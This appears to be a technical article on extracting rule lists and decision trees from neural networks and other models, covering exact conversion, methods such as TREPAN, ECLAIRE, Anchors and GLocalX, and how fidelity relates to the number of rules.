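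Another method works forward a step or two at a time, calculating a box that contains every state the system could be in. It can handle longer runs, but the boxes may be larger than necessary. Using trees made this method up to 21 times faster on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole. A network's formula needs an extra variable for every neuron, while a tree's formula links the inputs directly to the action. The trees became slower to run as the networks gained layers, so Chang and colleagues suggest checking the tree but using the network to control the system.

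### What a computer can do with exact rules

Exact trees can also test other explanation methods. A network and its exact tree give the same output for every input the conversion covers, so a method that explains outputs should give both the same explanation. Monke and colleagues tried this with LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, three methods that score how much each feature contributed to a decision. On an iris flower dataset, BreakDown's scores for the network and the tree differed by an average of 226% of their typical size. When the output was a number rather than a class, BreakDown's differences were usually below 5%. Monke and colleagues suggest the percentages for classes may look so large because most of the scores are close to zero.

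How efficiently a computer can answer questions about a set of rules depends on how the rules fit together. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues studied nine questions about classifiers with yes/no features, including how many inputs get a given class, which features are irrelevant, whether raising a feature can turn a "yes" into a "no", and which few features are enough to guarantee a particular decision. A computer can answer all nine efficiently for a decision tree. For unordered rule sets, ordered rule lists, forests of trees and the two kinds of neural network in the study, none of the nine has an efficient general method unless P = NP.

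Counting the inputs that get a "yes" can be harder for a set of rules than for a tree, because rules can overlap. With 20 yes/no features, the rules "if $x_1$, yes" and "if $x_2$, yes" each cover 524,288 inputs, but together they cover 786,432, because 262,144 inputs meet both conditions. With hundreds of rules, there can be far too many overlaps to work out. The paths of a tree never overlap, so a computer can add up the inputs at each "yes" leaf.

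Converting a network into a tree therefore makes these questions easy relative to the size of the tree, but the tree may be exponentially larger than the network. Because NN2Rules uses a fixed feature order, any two of its rules either cover no inputs in common or one contains the other. The 12,802 rules for Adult therefore work like the paths of a tree, and a computer can count the people the network would accept by adding up how many each rule covers, leaving out any rule contained in another. A shorter list whose rules partly overlap would be easier to read but could be harder to query.

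Rules that didn't come from an exact conversion need checking against the network, which is also hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that deciding whether given rules hold for a ReLU network on every input is co-NP-complete, even if each condition limits only a single feature. Fixing which neurons are on and off turns the network into a weighted sum, so a linear program can find an input with that pattern that breaks a rule, if one exists. However, there are exponentially many patterns to search. A small network may still be quick to check.

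Wurm also studies whether any ReLU network could satisfy all the rules in a given set, and whether the rules alone determine the output for every input. Both questions are co-NP-hard. An ordered rule list with a default class avoids both problems because it assigns every input exactly one class.

Another of Wurm's theorems concerns rules that restrict a network's numerical output, such as "if $x$ is over 2, the score is between 0 and 1". No finite set of such rules can determine the score of a ReLU network everywhere unless the score is constant. Wherever the score slopes, there is a small box in which each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere, and we can shift the scores in that box slightly without breaking any rule. This doesn't prevent a finite list from determining the class, since a small change in the score usually leaves the class the same. The exact trees can even reproduce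 the score, because their leaves contain formulas such as $-x$ instead of ranges.

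## How fidelity rises with the number of rules

Researchers who explain a whole model with rules usually accept some errors to get a shorter list. This often lowers average fidelity only a little, as Lal and Mithal found when they dropped most of the rules for the Adult network. But the dropped rules can still matter, depending on which cases they cover.

Lal and Mithal started from an exact list. Researchers more often train a surrogate on the model's answers, either treating the model as a black box or also using its internal values.

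### Asking the model for more examples

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, a black-box method, in the 1990s. It builds a decision tree from a network's answers without looking at the weights. An ordinary tree-learning program divides a fixed set of data at every split, so the lower splits are based on very few cases. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs and having the network classify them.

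It starts with a single leaf and repeats four steps:

1. Choose the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf.
2. Generate random inputs that meet all the conditions on the path to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 cases, including training cases.
3. Split the leaf using the test that best separates the network's answers.
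4. Close a new leaf if, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs there get the same class.

Craven and Shavlik stopped each tree at 15 splits to keep it readable.

The order in which TREPAN splits leaves determines what the tree leaves out. TREPAN scores each leaf by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which it disagrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04, while one that receives 2% and matches on half scores 0.01, so TREPAN splits the more common leaf first. The generated inputs also affect this choice. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can split on combinations of features that never occur in practice.

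The tests in the tree can count. "At least 3 of these 6 conditions hold" is a single test, but writing it as ordinary rules takes 20 conjunctions. This is one reason the trees are so small:

| Task | Splits | Fidelity | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 9.2 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
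| Protein coding (DNA) | 10.0 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 11.2 | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

A tree has one more leaf than it has splits, and each leaf is one rule, so these trees average 10 to 13 rules. C4.5, which learned from the original data instead of the network's answers, needed 155 splits for protein coding and was still less accurate.

On that task, though, the network was 3.8 points more accurate than C4.5, and TREPAN's tree kept only 1.1 of those points. The other 2.7 points must come from the 7.6% of cases where the tree and the network disagree, since they are equally accurate on the rest. A surrogate can therefore match a network on most cases and still lose much of the network's advantage in accuracy.

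A later method, TREPAC, also queries the model. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* uses statistical learning theory to estimate how many examples and splits the tree needs to reach a chosen error.

### Reading the layers

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, use the network's hidden layers as well as its answers. For each hidden layer, their method, ECLAIRE, first trains a tree to predict the network's answer from the outputs of that layer's neurons, and reads rules off it, such as "if neuron 3 is above 0.7 and neuron 8 is below 0.2, then the answer is yes".

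The rule isn't useful to a reader yet because its conditions refer to neurons. ECLAIRE therefore labels each training case by whether it meets those conditions, and trains a second tree to predict the label from the input features. Each path in the second tree that predicts the conditions are met becomes a final rule with the same class as the original. ECLAIRE combines the rules from all layers into one set, and the rules that fire on an input vote on its class.

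Two earlier methods, DeepRED and REM-D, translate each condition in a rule separately. If a rule has three conditions on neurons and each becomes ten rules about the inputs, combining them can produce 1,000 rules. ECLAIRE avoids this multiplication by translating the three conditions together.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a black-box baseline that trains one tree on the network's answers to the training cases:

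| Task | Black box: rules | Black box: fidelity | ECLAIRE: rules | ECLAIRE: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 1 | 53.0% | 87 | 91.4% |
| Breast cancer, ER status | 22 | 93.0% | 48 | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, tumor type | 13 | 89.3% | 30 | 89.4% |
| MAGIC (telescope data) | 58 | 85.4% | 396 | 87.4% |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 151 | 94.1% | 1,485 | 94.6% |
| Letters (26 classes) | 468 | 60.3% | 1,219 | 55.7% |

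The XOR task has ten features between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Splitting on any single feature leaves the two classes almost evenly mixed, so the baseline finds no useful first split and returns only a default. ECLAIRE does far better but produces 87 rules, even though two rules and a default describe the task perfectly. Because the network gives the right answer 96.6% of the time, this smaller set would also agree with the network 96.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for ECLAIRE. The number of rules can therefore depend more on the extraction method than on the model.

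Results can also vary between runs. In a later comparison in *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), ECLAIRE's rules were 99.5% accurate on one split of the data and about 65% accurate on another.

### Why the curve flattens

On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE used ten times as many rules as the baseline, and its fidelity was half a percentage point higher. This compares two different methods, and most studies report only one or two sizes for each model. Studies that vary size more systematically often measure it in units other than rules.

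Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, varied the depth of surrogate trees from one level to five, which allows up to 32 rules. Fidelity generally rose with depth, but on some datasets the curve was almost flat, so a tree with very few rules did nearly as well as the largest. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots fidelity against the number of features a surrogate uses. There, tree surrogates reached their highest fidelity early and then got worse, because the deeper splits fitted accidents of the training cases. (A competing method in the same study kept improving, but the study measured its fidelity on the cases used to fit it, where overfitting doesn't show.)

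*MOSS* (2025) measures fit at different numbers of rules, though it trains the rule sets on data instead of on a model's answers. On a dataset about computer activity, 5 rules explained 75% of the variation in the outcome, 10 explained 85%, 15 explained 89%, and both 20 and 25 explained 90%. On a dataset from a simulated robot arm, the figures were 30% with 5 rules, 39% with 10, 45% with 15, 49% with 20 and 52% with 25, so the fit was still improving at 25 rules.

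Trees that imitate control networks differ just as much. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves. CartPole, a pole-balancing task, needed far fewer, but on two complex simulated walking and running tasks the trees still performed much worse than the networks they imitated.

The fidelity curve flattens even for a perfectly regular model, so a flat curve doesn't show that a few rules have captured the model and only noise remains. For the square with a diagonal boundary, going from 1% error to 0.1% takes another 450 rules. This removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, but the curve looks completely flat on a graph. All of those errors are on borderline cases, which the model classifies by the same simple policy as the rest.

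A curve can also flatten because training has run out of examples or because the conditions don't suit the model. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained two surrogates for a network that reconfigures a power grid, and the one with far more rules was less faithful. A tree with 100 leaves chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states, while a forest with about 95,000 leaves did so in 63.3%.

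### What average fidelity leaves out

Fidelity can be a poor measure of how an omitted exception affects real applicants, as the bank's loan model shows. Leaving out the exception for applicants under 25 with at least ten years of credit history lowers fidelity over all possible inputs by 8.3 points but affects nobody, because no such applicants exist. Leaving out the exception for people in their forties with short credit histories lowers it by only 0.2 points, but the explanation is then wrong for every applicant that exception covers.

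Measuring fidelity on real applicants would fix the first problem but not the second. Fidelity weights each disagreement by how often it occurs, regardless of how serious it is. If the people in their forties make up 0.2% of applicants, a list that gets all of them wrong has the same fidelity as one that makes the same number of errors scattered among borderline cases.

This can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model approves 90% of 9,000 applicants from one group and 70% of 1,000 from another. A surrogate that changes 200 of the smaller group's refusals to approvals and copies every other decision has 98% fidelity. It approves 90% of each group, so the explanation no longer shows the 20-point gap. *Fairwashing* (2019) uses its title word for cases like this, where a high-fidelity surrogate is significantly less unfair than the model it is supposed to explain.

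Fidelity can differ between groups without anyone intending it. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) tested surrogates of whole models and found that fidelity for a subgroup differed from the average by as much as 13.5%.

If one class is much more common, a surrogate can score well while explaining almost nothing about the model. On ECLAIRE's tumor-type task, 91.3% of patients belong to one class, so predicting that class for everyone would be more accurate than ECLAIRE's 30 rules, which are right 88.9% of the time. Ramon and colleagues found a more extreme case in a model that predicts which Flickr photos will attract comments. Their rules based on the original features had 63.2% fidelity, but predicting "no" every time would give about 63%. The rules scored 0.84% on a measure that combines the share of their "yes" predictions that match the model with the share of the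 model's "yes" predictions that they reproduce.

Reporting fidelity separately for each class, each group of people and the model's errors, as Lal and Mithal did for errors, would reveal many of these failures. Another option is to test each rule individually. *ReasonX* (2026) samples 10,000 inputs from the region a rule covers and measures how often the model predicts the rule's class. Rare rules therefore get as many test cases as common ones, but the samples ignore correlations between features and so may include unrealistic people.

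### Shortening a list without changing it

We can delete some rules and conditions without lowering fidelity. In the loan model's tree, the path that refuses young newcomers asking for over 40,000 has two unnecessary conditions. "Under 10 years of credit history" is redundant because "under 2 years" implies it. We can also drop "under 25", because other paths refuse the same kind of applicant at 25 and over. Without the age condition, this rule covers those older applicants too, so we can delete the rules that existed only for them.

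In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) call the first kind of redundancy local and the second global. They test for both with a SAT solver, a program that searches for an input satisfying a logical formula. To test a condition, they have the solver look for an input that fails that condition, meets the rule's other conditions, and isn't covered by another rule for the same class. If no such input exists, the condition can be removed.

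All 175 classification trees in the study from scikit-learn, a widely used software library, contained globally redundant conditions. On average, a third of the conditions in a tree were redundant in this way. Another program, which searches for optimal trees instead of choosing one split at a time, produced less redundancy, with an average of 10% in the trees that had any. Whole rules were rarely redundant. None of the trees, whose paths never overlap, had a redundant rule, and 16 of the 127 rule sets from the program Orange had at least one.

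Lossless cleaning can make rules much shorter, but it often leaves their number almost unchanged. The result also depends on the order of deletion. The checks can be slow. For 21 further scikit-learn trees, the analysis didn't finish within an hour.

### Pruning and the rare classes

Pruning also removes rules that have an effect, if the effect seems small enough. In *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues (2026) pruned trees that classify network traffic. These trees were the classifiers themselves, not surrogates, but the results show what pruning tends to remove.

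On one dataset, pruning made the trees up to 4,500 times smaller, leaving 177 nodes, without reducing accuracy. But the F1 score, which gives more weight to finding each class, fell because the pruned tree had lost rare classes. The data has 15 classes, including six kinds of malicious traffic that each make up at most 1% of it. Deleting every rule for one of these attacks can lower accuracy by at most one point, and the pruning program optimized accuracy. On another dataset, where all 20 classes were equally common, pruning made the trees 293 times smaller, leaving 122 nodes, without lowering accuracy or F1.

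The number of rules needed also depends on how a pruning program estimates each rule's value. RuleCOSI+ takes the rules from every tree in a forest, merges them, and removes rules and conditions that don't seem to help. It judges each rule by counting the training cases it covers, so a rule that covers five cases of the same class looks perfect. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) replaces these counts during the search with smoothed estimates that combine evidence about each condition. On 23 datasets, this reduced the number of rules by a median of 38.7% for random forests and 38.5% for boosted trees, with no statistically detectable change in fidelity.

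Obregon also compared other methods on the same random forests:

| Method | Rules | Total conditions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefragTrees | 3.2 | 18 | 76.2% |
| inTrees | 14.9 | 43 | 88.2% |
| RCProb | 20.0 | 112 | 91.6% |
| RuleCOSI+ | 35.8 | 149 | 90.9% |

The remaining rules are longer, with 17.3% more conditions each for random forests, so the total number of conditions fell by only 20.1%. RCProb's lists still classify about one case in twelve differently from the forests. An exact alternative is to compile a forest into the smallest single tree that behaves identically, which Vidal and Schiffer showed how to do in 2020. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard.

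### Better conditions

Choosing better conditions can both raise fidelity and shorten the list. Ramon and colleagues studied models with thousands of sparse features, such as which of 5,357 Facebook pages a person has liked. A rule about one page applies to hardly anyone, so the researchers grouped related pages automatically and used conditions on the share of a person's likes in each group. With at most 32 rules, this raised fidelity by an average of 6 points across nine datasets. Fidelity rose from 75.1% to 81.7% for the Facebook model and from 63.2% to 83.7% for the Flickr model.

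However, a reader has to know what the groups mean. The Facebook rules use 70 groups averaging 77 pages each, and the rule count doesn't include the groups' definitions. Categories made by people are easier to understand but may fit the model less well. They gave 77.7% fidelity on Facebook and 71.5% on a set of film ratings, where using the individual films did better.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports larger gains for models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. Its method finds small sets of facts that guarantee individual decisions, then uses them as conditions in a tree. On the Cora dataset it reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an existing method reached 78.6% with 318. On PubMed it reached 99.9% with 31 rules, while the existing method reached 69.7% with 153. Both methods limited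 their trees to the same depth, so the existing method's conditions, rather than the model, accounted for much of its error and many of its rules.

### Changing the model instead

Engineers can also train a model to be easy to imitate. Tree regularization penalizes a network during training for the size of the tree needed to match it, which favors networks that small trees can match. The explanation gets shorter because the model has changed, and the new model may be less accurate.

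*Bern2Edge* (2026) takes a related approach to the MAGIC data, training a smaller network to imitate the kind of network ECLAIRE used and extracting rules from the smaller one. These rules were as accurate as ECLAIRE's, but they describe the smaller network, so they are faithful to the original only as far as the two networks agree. The networks in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) correspond in structure to logical formulas, so one can read off an exact formula when every neuron meets a certain condition.

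The most direct option is to use a short rule list as the model. Its fidelity is 100% at any length, and any loss shows up as lower accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, for high-stakes decisions such as bail and parole. Rudin argued that a surrogate gives false explanations when it disagrees with the model, and that if it never disagreed, it could replace the model. Rudin also argued that for data with meaningful features, careful work often produces an interpretable model about as accurate as a black box.

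The comparisons above partly support this. In Obregon's tests, an ordinary tree trained directly on the data matched RCProb's rules, with both scoring 0.828 on macro-F1, an average over classes. The tree took a hundredth of a second to train, while RCProb took 13 seconds after the forest had been trained. Anyone who only wants a short, accurate list may not need the forest, although RCProb gave much better probability estimates. But the forests scored 0.851, and Craven and Shavlik's networks beat C4.5 on all four tasks, by up to 13.5 points. Users have to test whether a short list is accurate enough for each problem.

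Ramon and colleagues report that on one dataset, from a Czech dating site, small trees were right in 94.4% of cases and the black box in only 82.7%. They conclude that such a problem doesn't need a black box. However, their figures for this dataset are inconsistent. They also list a rule set that is 99.6% accurate and agrees with the black box 93.1% of the time. With two classes, rules that accurate could agree with this black box at most 83.1% of the time.

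Siala and colleagues raise the different objection that rule models also need explaining. For example, a bank might by default approve a loan of 10,000 to a 45-year-old with 20 years of credit history. To explain the approval, we need facts about the applicant that rule out every exception. Here age and credit history are enough. With hundreds of overlapping exceptions, finding a minimal set of such facts is NP-hard, so a person can't be expected to do it by hand.

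Using rules as the model doesn't guarantee an easy explanation for each decision. A surrogate list has the same problem and is also sometimes wrong about the model. Siala and colleagues prove that, when each condition fixes a feature's value, a rule is a minimal explanation if the set has no redundant conditions and no two rules for different classes can fire on the same input. Trees always meet the second requirement, but all 175 scikit-learn trees had redundant conditions. The rule sets from Orange had few redundant conditions, but on average about half of the pairs of rules for different classes could fire on the same input.

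## Collecting local explanations into a description of the whole model

When a model refuses someone a loan, that person usually wants to know about their own case. Methods that explain one decision at a time can help even when the model is far too large to convert into exact rules. If every decision has a short rule, collecting enough of these rules should eventually describe the whole model. The number of rules needed depends on how much each one covers and how often they contradict each other.

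### A rule for one decision

Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to build a rule by adding conditions one at a time. The bank's original loan model, the one with three exceptions, refuses a 30-year-old with one year of credit history who asks for 45,000. To explain this refusal, Anchors starts with an empty rule that applies to everyone and considers conditions this applicant meets, such as "history under 2 years" or "loan over 40,000". It estimates each condition's precision by running the model on generated inputs that meet the condition but vary in their other features. If all inputs are equally likely, the model refuses 21% of people with under 2 years of history and 11% of those asking for over 40,000, so the history condition looks better. Adding the loan condition raises the precision to 100%, and the search can stop.

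To avoid wasting samples on poor candidate rules, Anchors keeps a confidence interval for each candidate and draws more samples only for the current best rule and its strongest competitor, until the gap between them is clear enough. It also keeps ten partial rules at each step, in case the best first condition doesn't lead to a good rule. It returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that pass the precision threshold. A rule that lists every feature of the input always passes, so the search must end. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that for text, the standard code looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more.

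*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, a method that fits a small decision tree around the input. To generate training examples, LORE copies the input and alters the copies over ten generations, swapping values between them, replacing some values at random, and favoring copies that stay close to the original. The tree needs examples from both sides of the model's boundary, so one run looks for neighbors with the same class as the input and another for neighbors with the other class, about 1,000 in total. LORE then trains the tree on the model's predictions for these neighbors, and the path the input follows through the tree becomes the rule.

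Other paths in the tree show what would change the decision. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 under the rule "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse". The applicant fails only one condition on each of two paths to approval. One path requires an income over 900, and the other requires a different job.

Guidotti and colleagues compared these local trees with a single tree for all the test cases. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the local trees had fewer than 5 levels on average and the single tree had 12. The local trees gave the input the same class as the model 94% of the time, compared with 90% for the single tree. A local tree can disagree with the model about the input it explains because LORE favors neighbors that differ from the input, so the tree may never train on the input itself.

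### How much one rule covers

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over 10 numeric features. A rule that keeps each feature within half its range covers

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

of them. With 20 features, the same kind of rule covers about one input in a million. For a rule with ten conditions to cover 5% of inputs, each condition has to allow 74% of its feature's range, and with 100 conditions each has to allow 97%.

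A rule's coverage depends only on the features it mentions. Three conditions that each allow half a feature's range cover 12.5% of inputs, whether the model has ten features or a thousand. Coverage drops sharply when a decision depends on many features at once, which often happens near a decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from the Adult income data, in which a model predicts a 57% probability that a blue-collar worker earns over $50,000. Almost any change to the worker's description flips the prediction, and the rule that Anchors finds uses nine of the twelve features listed.

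Their average coverage across three datasets and three kinds of model ranged from 1.1% for a neural network that predicts rearrest to 28.6% for a logistic regression that predicts bad loans.

If every rule covers a share $p$ of inputs, covering all of them takes at least $1/p$ rules. At 5% coverage, that is at least 20 rules, and 20 are enough only if none of them overlap. Local methods choose each rule for one input, independently of the other rules, so overlaps are common. If the rules overlap at random, each new one covers 5% of what the earlier ones missed, so $k$ rules leave a share $0.95^k$ uncovered. Twenty rules then cover 64% of inputs, and 90 cover 99%. Each further tenfold reduction in the uncovered share takes about 45 more rules.

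| Coverage of each rule | Minimum to cover everything | To cover 99% with random overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 28.6% | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | 90 |
| 1.1% | 91 | 417 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,714 |

A default rule reduces these numbers. With "approve" as the default for the loan model, the other rules need to cover only the 10% of inputs that the model refuses.

### Why the list keeps growing

Suppose an analyst goes through applicants in the order they arrive and adds a rule whenever no existing rule covers the next one. If each rule covers 5% of inputs and the rules overlap at random, the analyst keeps adding rules, but less and less often. About one applicant in ten still needs a new rule after the first 45 rules, and about one in a hundred after 90.

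Rules of equal size make the growth look slower than it often is. On the square where the model answers "yes" when $x + y$ exceeds 1, the inputs without a rule are all close to the diagonal, where each new rule adds little. Suppose the analyst gives every uncovered "yes" input a box that starts on the diagonal and reaches the top right corner of the square. After $k$ rules, the uncovered triangles have a total area of at least about $1/(2k)$, which is the chance that the next random input needs another rule. If $n$ is the number of inputs so far, then

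$$\frac{dk}{dn} \approx \frac{1}{2k}, \quad \text{so} \quad k \approx \sqrt{n}.$$

The triangles are not all the same size, so the true count is somewhat higher. The analyst has a little over 100 rules after 10,000 inputs and a little over 1,000 after a million, even though every rule is exact and many cover a large part of the square.

This gets worse as the boundary slants across more features. With $d$ such features, the earlier lower bound on the error of $k$ boxes implies that the list grows at least in proportion to $n^{(d-1)/d}$. At that rate, with ten features, ten times as many inputs require about eight times as many rules, so most new inputs near the boundary still need their own rule.

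A list can also lack a rule because no case that requires it has come up yet. The retrained loan model's fourth exception, for people in their forties with short credit histories, affects 550 of the 266,450 possible inputs. If applicants are a random sample of these inputs, there is a 37% chance that a file of 480 applicants contains nobody the exception affects, in which case an analyst working from that file has no reason to write the rule.

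### When two local rules conflict

A local method with a precision threshold of 95% could explain the approval of a typical 45-year-old with the rule "if the applicant is 25 or older, approve". For the original loan model, this rule covers 90% of inputs with 98% precision. But it also covers the 30-year-old newcomer who asked for 45,000, whose own decision is explained by the rule "if the history is under 2 years and the loan is over 40,000, refuse".

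Exact rules can't conflict like this, because the model gives each input only one class. When two approximate rules conflict, on every input they share at least one of them is wrong, so they can't share more inputs than their combined number of errors. In this example the rules share 1,320 inputs, and the approval rule is wrong on all of them.

Ribeiro and colleagues consider conflicts unlikely, because each rule has high precision and well-chosen rules overlap little. If one occurs, they suggest alerting the user, investigating further and perhaps raising the precision threshold. With a threshold of 99%, the approval rule above would need another condition.

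Another approach is to use whichever rule has the higher precision, as *CFIRE* does. This works for the newcomer, because the refusal rule's precision is 100% and the approval rule's is 98%. But it can fail if the narrower rule is slightly inaccurate. Suppose the refusal rule applies to requests over 39,000 instead of over 40,000. It then also refuses newcomers who ask for exactly 40,000, whom the model usually approves, and its precision falls to 91%. The approval rule now takes precedence in every conflict, so the list approves newcomers aged 25 or over who ask for 40,000 or more, and is wrong for ten in every eleven of them. An ordered list with the narrower rule first would be wrong for only one in eleven.

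### Selecting and merging local rules

An analyst who has a rule for every case on file can usually discard most of the rules. Ribeiro and colleagues select rules greedily, each time taking the one that covers the most remaining cases. For any number of rules, this covers at least 63% as many cases as the best possible selection of the same size. In their experiments, ten selected rules could cover about 50% of the test cases. The rules for their boosted trees that predict rearrest had an average coverage of 4.8%. Ten rules with that coverage each would cover about 39% of cases if they overlapped at random.

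Starting with rules that each cover more cases also helps. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, look for rules with no counterexample in the dataset. Suppose the model refuses an applicant. Each fact about the applicant rules out the approved people for whom that fact is false, so a rule has no counterexample if its conditions together rule out every approved person. Finding the shortest rule therefore means choosing the fewest conditions that do this, which is the minimum set cover problem. Their programs produced short rules for several credit-risk models in seconds.

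One can also look for the rule that covers the most people. *Explaining with Greater Support* gives an example from the FICO credit data, where the model predicted default for all 594 people with an external risk estimate of at most 63 and an average account age of at most 48 months. That is about 6% of the dataset, so covering everyone would take at least 17 rules of this size. Two such rules can't conflict about anyone in the dataset, but they can conflict about a new applicant.

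CFIRE builds rules that can each cover multiple cases. It uses a local method to score how much each feature contributed to a decision, then finds groups of features that matter together in at least 1% of the cases in a class. For each group, it draws a box around the relevant cases and splits the box if too many cases from other classes fall inside. It then greedily selects boxes until they cover the class.

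The CFIRE paper tested this on 50 neural networks trained on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, with 1,975 cases to explain. Anchors needed an average of 68 rules to cover as many cases as possible, and those rules had an F1 score of 0.89. F1 here combines how often the rules agree with the model and how many cases they cover. Limited to 14 rules, the average number CFIRE used, Anchors scored 0.56, while CFIRE scored 0.86. Anchors therefore needed many of its 68 rules only because it built each one from a single case.

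CFIRE's advantage varied across the 14 datasets. On a wine dataset, it scored 0.66 with about 4 rules, while unlimited Anchors selection scored 0.87 with about 10. On abalone, CFIRE scored slightly higher but used 25 rules, compared with 12 for Anchors.

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the local rules as it combines them. It starts with one LORE rule per case and repeatedly merges the two most similar sets of rules, measuring similarity by how many cases both sets cover. It keeps a merge if this doesn't worsen a score that rewards fidelity and penalizes long rules.

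If two rules for the same class cover a case, the program joins them by widening their shared conditions and dropping the others. For example, "50 or older and an office clerk, refuse" and "40 or older, an office clerk and asking for over 5,000, refuse" become "40 or older and an office clerk, refuse". The new rule also covers a 42-year-old clerk asking for 1,000, whom neither original rule covered. Setzu and colleagues accept this risk because the exact alternative, deleting only rules that another rule fully covers, would leave the list almost as local as before.

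If the rules predict different classes, the program keeps the more faithful one and cuts back the other. In the paper's example, the more faithful rule predicts refusal for unemployed people aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000, and the other predicts acceptance for managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, the acceptance rule covers only managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for 8,000 to 10,000. This leaves a 40-year-old manager asking for 20,000 without a rule, even though the refusal rule applies only to unemployed people.

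The cut loses so much because it subtracts the ranges one feature at a time. Removing only the true overlap between two boxes often leaves an L-shaped region, which takes two or more rules to describe. GLocalX limits the number of rules by dropping the rest of that region, and it uses a default for cases that no rule covers.

For a random forest trained on COMPAS, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, with a fidelity of 86%. Setzu and colleagues had set the program to keep the six rules with the highest fidelity, so six is not the number at which merging stopped. Three of the six cover only cases that another rule for the same class already covers. They would be redundant in an ordinary rule set, but they can still affect predictions here because GLocalX applies the most accurate rule when rules conflict. A narrow rule may therefore override a conflicting rule that its wider version would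 not.

| Method | Model | Cases explained | Rules kept | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, no limit on selection | Networks, HELOC | 1,975 | 68 | F1 0.89 |
| Anchors, limited selection | Networks, HELOC | 1,975 | 14 | F1 0.56 |
| CFIRE | Networks, HELOC | 1,975 | 14 | F1 0.86 |
| GLocalX | Random forest, COMPAS | 1,515 | 6 | Fidelity 86% |

The large reductions in the table don't show that the discarded rules were redundant, since none of the final lists is exact.

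### Exact local reasons in a citation network

The August 2026 study *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* starts from local explanations that come with a guarantee. Its models predict a scientific paper's topic from the words in that paper and in papers up to two citation links away. Each occurrence of a word adds a fixed amount to each topic's score, so a program can calculate the worst case directly.

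The study's method, AXSGC, starts with all the word occurrences that the model uses for a paper and tries to remove them one at a time. It removes an occurrence if the predicted topic would still score at least as high as every other topic, even with all the removed occurrences that help it absent and all those that hurt it present. The remaining occurrences form a minimal reason, a set that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any one of them were left out.

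These reasons can be very long, with a median of 32 word occurrences on Cora (2,708 papers) and 292 on PubMed (19,717 papers). They also refer to particular neighboring papers, so the reasons for two similar papers may have nothing in common. AXSGC therefore replaces each occurrence with a more general condition, such as "the reason includes this word from a paper one link away". It then trains a single tree on these conditions to predict the model's answers, and each path becomes a rule.

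The study limited both AXSGC and LogicXGNN, the existing method it used for comparison, to trees with 12 levels:

| Dataset | AXSGC: rules | AXSGC: fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 6 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| Cora | 77 | 90.7% | 318 | 78.6% |
| Citeseer | 72 | 83.5% | 445 | 76.6% |
| PubMed | 31 | 99.9% | 153 | 69.7% |

The PubMed result may be unreliable, because the paper also gives 99.9% as the model's own accuracy on that dataset, and one of the two figures may be a copying error.

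AXSGC's rules were also broader. Its ten broadest rules covered 80% of Cora and 99% of PubMed, compared with 35% and 53% for LogicXGNN's top ten. On PubMed, AXSGC's rules were also shorter, with an average of 4.2 conditions compared with LogicXGNN's 7.6. On Cora and Citeseer, both methods needed eight to ten conditions per rule.

AXSGC's conditions probably account for its shorter lists. The study suggests that many papers' reasons share a common core, so one rule can cover them all, but it doesn't test this.

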